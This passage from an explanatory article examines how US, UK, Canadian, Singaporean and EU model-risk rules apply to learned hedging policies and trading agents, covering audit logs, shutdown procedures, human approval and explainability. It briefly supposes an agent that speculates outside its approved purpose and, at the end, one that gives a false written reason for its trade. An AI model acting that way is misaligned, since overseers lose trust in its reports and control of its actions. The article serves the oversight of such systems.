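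The third component is ongoing monitoring for changes in markets, products or clients that make a model less reliable. If performance deteriorates, the bank may recalibrate the model, rebuild it or apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to its output. In 2022 volatility hardly rose as the index fell, which justified at most about a third of the average gap of 0.045 units between Zernikov's network and the benchmark. A risk manager who had noticed this during the year could have added 0.03 units back to each hedge while the developers retrained the network. This would have changed the policy, so she would also have had to test the network and the adjustment together.

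Orrick lists several procedures that SR 26-2 no longer describes, including analyzing overrides and verifying computer code. A hedging desk should keep doing both.

A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validation is complete. After a crash, for instance, a desk may want to replace a policy that was trained on calmer markets. The agencies then expect the bank to watch the model's limitations more closely, warn the people who use it, and apply controls such as limits on its use. One suitable limit would be to execute only part of the hedge gap.

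### Models from outside suppliers

The same principles apply when a bank buys its hedging model, although the supplier may refuse to disclose the code, the training data or the method. Sound practice under SR 26-2 includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and monitoring its results. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the changes.

Without the supplier's code, a bank can still test the model on calls for which the right hedge is obvious, and increase the existing hedge from zero to see whether the model avoids trading. But only the supplier can check for speculation by retraining the policy with nothing to hedge. A bank should ask for that test, and for the simulator's average price rise, before it signs the contract.

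### Guidance that examiners can't enforce

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually many or complex models, plausibly including one that hedges a large options book with a learned model.

The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and failure to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". But a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank merely because its model inventory departs from the guidance, but could act if the bank let an untested policy hedge a large book and this amounted to an unsafe practice. Until the agencies bring such a case, banks have to guess what would count as unsafe.

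In the meantime, all three agencies have been questioning banks about AI agents, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. The agencies asked what limits the banks set, whether they could track and audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. Those questions centred on cybersecurity, but a bank with a hedging agent would need the same answers.

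Some critics want supervisors to have firmer powers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It asks whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each AI agent. The earlier UK survey, in which most firms named three or more accountable persons or bodies, suggests that many would struggle to do so.

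### Is a trade a "quantitative estimate"?

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method, system or approach that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A Black-Scholes delta fits because it estimates how much the call's price will change. A hedging policy outputs 0.470, which is an instruction to trade. A bank that wanted to keep the policy out of its model inventory could argue that the policy doesn't estimate anything.

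That argument is weak. Training produced 0.470 because the program calculated that hedges like it would keep the simulated risk low, so the number is an estimate of the best hedge. The definition also covers whole systems, and this system includes a simulator and a risk measure that both produce estimates. It would be strange to require a bank to validate a model that calculates the delta for a trader but not a model that trades on her behalf.

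A deep hedging policy applies the kinds of theory that the definition requires, even though the definition omits the word "mathematical". A bank could argue otherwise, because some specialists call deep hedging a numerical method for a control problem, which sounds like mathematics rather than statistics, economics or finance. But CVaR is a financial measure of risk, and simulators such as the Heston model are statistical descriptions of prices.

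It is less clear whether a distilled formula counts as a model. Zernikov's formula for 2016 fits into one spreadsheet cell, and the agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, from their definition of a model. But the formula contains the Black-Scholes delta, and its constant came from imitating a trained network. A bank shouldn't be able to avoid validation by rewriting a network as a shorter and slightly different policy, so it is safer to treat the formula as a model.

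### When does a hedging model become an agent?

The principles in SR 26-2 apply to AI models, except for generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 doesn't define. The agencies say only that these two types are new and changing quickly, and that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them.

Reinforcement learning specialists call any program that chooses actions an "agent", and by that definition the guidance would not cover any hedging policy. The agencies probably meant something narrower, such as a system that plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. A network that turns four market inputs into a hedge ratio is more like a conventional pricing model.

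But an OCC (2026) framework for bank examiners, published on 4 November, suggests a wider meaning of "agent". It gives the example of a "simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions", which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. If a set of simple rules can be an agent because it has authority to transact, so can a hedging network that sends its own orders. Supervisors would most likely treat four systems as follows.

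| System | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A network proposes a hedge to a trader | Inside SR 26-2 |
| The same network sends its own orders | Unclear, so the bank should apply SR 26-2 and consider the OCC framework |
| A language model describes the network's hedge | The language model is outside SR 26-2 and the network inside |
| A language model chooses hedges and places orders | Outside SR 26-2, and a main subject of the OCC framework |

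The weights and the hedge are the same in the second row as in the first. A bank would be no safer if it dropped the validation once the network had permission to trade, because that permission makes a faulty hedge more dangerous.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top supervisor, said on 1 May that the guidance covers traditional models and basic AI applications, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The footnote in SR 26-2 is broader and covers all AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, however advanced. A bank should follow the text, which covers deep hedging even though few people would call it basic.

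Markets and regulators once treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, although some of it consisted of repackaged mortgages (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). The shared label hid the build-up of risk before the 2008 crisis. Using the single label "agent" could also hide large differences between systems, since a language model may respond differently to the same market conditions each time, whereas a fixed hedging network normally won't.

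In April the agencies said they would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. In May, the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as planned. It does not seem to have appeared by the end of November 2026. A bank that wants to comment can check the Federal Register, where US agencies publish such requests.

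Two similar requests concern other matters. One, from March 2021, was about banks' general use of AI (Reg Report, *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting*, 2021). The other, a recent request from the FDIC, is about its technology examinations (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

### What the OCC's examiners may look for

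The OCC framework calls AI "super intelligence", the US government's new name for it. It covers uses including market activities and risk management. It creates no new requirements for banks, but it indicates what an examiner might ask about a language model used for hedging.

She might start with the system's purpose. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that a bank may set testable limits on a system's use. Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For a hedging desk, this would include a profitable bet on a rising market, which a review of results alone would give no reason to question.

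The examiner would then consider the possible consequences. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the main factors, which include autonomy, financial impact and whether the bank can reverse an action. The framework has four risk tiers, and the highest includes partly or fully autonomous systems with a high financial impact. An agent that hedged a large options book without approval would probably belong there. Reversibility depends on the instrument. A bank can buy back index futures within minutes, perhaps at a worse price, but may need days to exit a ten-year swap.

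Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the test of explainability as whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies its legal obligations, such as the notice telling a person why a lender refused them credit. Hedges involve no borrower who needs an explanation, so the nearest legal duty is to show which risk the trade was meant to reduce. A bank can do that without knowing how much each input contributed to the model's output of 0.470.

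Under the framework, a person can approve each action beforehand or monitor the system with the power to intervene. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop an action, and an approval that amounts to clicking a button may not be meaningful. Greenberg Traurig adds that large volumes of approvals can undermine oversight. The bank that makes 31,200 hedging decisions a day could not meet this standard by having one trader approve them all.

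Conventional validation may also be inadequate for systems that change often or give different answers to similar prompts. A validator would have to give a language model the same market data many times and study the full range of hedges it proposes. If the model usually sells 0.50 units but sells nothing in one run out of 200, a ten-run test has about a 95% chance of missing the fault.

Finally, the bank should be able to investigate and stop the system. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) mentions records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions, and procedures to suspend a system and reverse harmful actions. Any learned hedging policy needs a similar decision log and fallback hedge, whether or not a regulator calls it an agent.

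### Expectations in the UK, Canada, Singapore and the EU

Other regulators define models more broadly than the US agencies. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, covers methods that turn input data into quantitative or qualitative output. The definition in Guideline E-23, which Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published in September 2025, refers to results and explicitly includes AI methods. A system that outputs 0.470 is a model under either definition, whether that number is an estimate or an instruction.

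The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They cover generative AI and AI agents, the two categories that SR 26-2 leaves out.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. In finance, the list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It doesn't include trading or hedging, so the Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to a model that hedges a bank's options. The bank must still follow general risk management rules, and the automated trading rules where they apply. The European Central Bank added machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025, but that guide covers models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements.

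The table describes each text as of the date shown, and regulators may have amended some of them since.

| Text | Scope | Explainability | Human oversight | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Complex models, mainly at banks above $30 billion, without generative or agentic AI | One possible form of evidence | Effective challenge of the model | Guidance without enforceable standards | Issued 17 April 2026 |
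| US, OCC framework | Mainly generative and agentic AI at banks that the OCC supervises | A factor in rating risk | Prior approval or active monitoring | Resource for examiners | Issued 4 November 2026 |
| UK, SS1/23 | All models at UK banks with permission to use internal models for capital | A factor in judging complexity | Independent validation and an accountable senior manager | Supervisory expectations | In effect since May 2024 |
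| Canada, E-23 | Models, including AI, at federally regulated financial institutions | Considered according to the model's risk | A model's autonomy affects its risk rating | Supervisory guideline | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines | AI at all financial institutions | Proportionate to the risk of the use | Proportionate to the risk of the use | Proposed guidelines | Proposed November 2025 |
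| EU, AI Act | Strictest duties for listed high-risk uses, which exclude hedging | Required for high-risk uses | Required for high-risk uses | Binding law | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in |

An international bank would do best to build its process around the broadest definitions, because if it left a hedging network out of its US inventory over the word "estimates", it would probably still have to include the network in its UK inventory.

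### Funds outside bank supervision

SR 26-2 applies to banking organisations, so an independent hedge fund can train a hedging policy without following it. The fund's manager still has duties to its clients, and the SEC obtained penalties from Two Sigma without needing a rule on model risk.

US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds face more specific rules. Under the SEC's rule 18f-4, a fund that makes more than limited use of derivatives must appoint a derivatives risk manager, run regular stress tests and keep its estimated losses within a limit. These duties apply whether a person or a model chooses the hedge, and the rule doesn't require the fund to explain the model. The rule usually doesn't cover hedge funds that sell only to wealthy or professional investors.

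The proposed Singapore guidelines would be broader, because they cover fund managers as well as banks. Elsewhere, investors may have more influence than supervisors. A pension fund, for example, can make independent validation and access to the decision log conditions of its contract with a fund manager.

### Explanations or evidence of performance?

Regulators and banks have argued for years about how much explanation regulators should demand. Risk.net reported in *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* that banks worried a request for information from US regulators might lead to rules that stifle useful models for being hard to explain.

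In *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues found that few authorities had specific rules on explaining AI, but that general guidance on models often assumes that a bank can explain them. Banks can't always rely on techniques such as SHAP for this, because the explanations may be inaccurate or unstable. The paper suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards such as closer monitoring and human oversight. For models that set capital requirements, supervisors could restrict the use of complex AI or set a minimum for the result.

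This is a sensible compromise for models whose performance a bank can measure quickly, but a modest advantage in hedging can take years to show. A supervisor who accepted performance instead of an explanation would therefore be relying mostly on simulations and backtests. She should at least ask for results on real prices after trading costs, a comparison with a simple hedge, and tests in simulated markets that the developers did not choose.

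Requiring an explanation of every hedge would be no better. The bank could produce Shapley values for all 31,200 daily decisions, but there is little experimental evidence that reading them would help reviewers catch more faults. A specific reason for the hedge gap is more useful, because a validator can test it.

Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, wants to change what regulators mean by explainability for language models. Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that he favours techniques that focus on decisions, rather than academic analysis of the model, and that take advantage of the particular nature of language models. A bank could apply this idea by running counterfactual checks on a hedging agent's written reasons. If the agent's written reason for selling 0.470 units is to save on trading costs, but it sells the same amount when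 trading is free, the bank has good reason to reject the explanation and withhold permission to trade.
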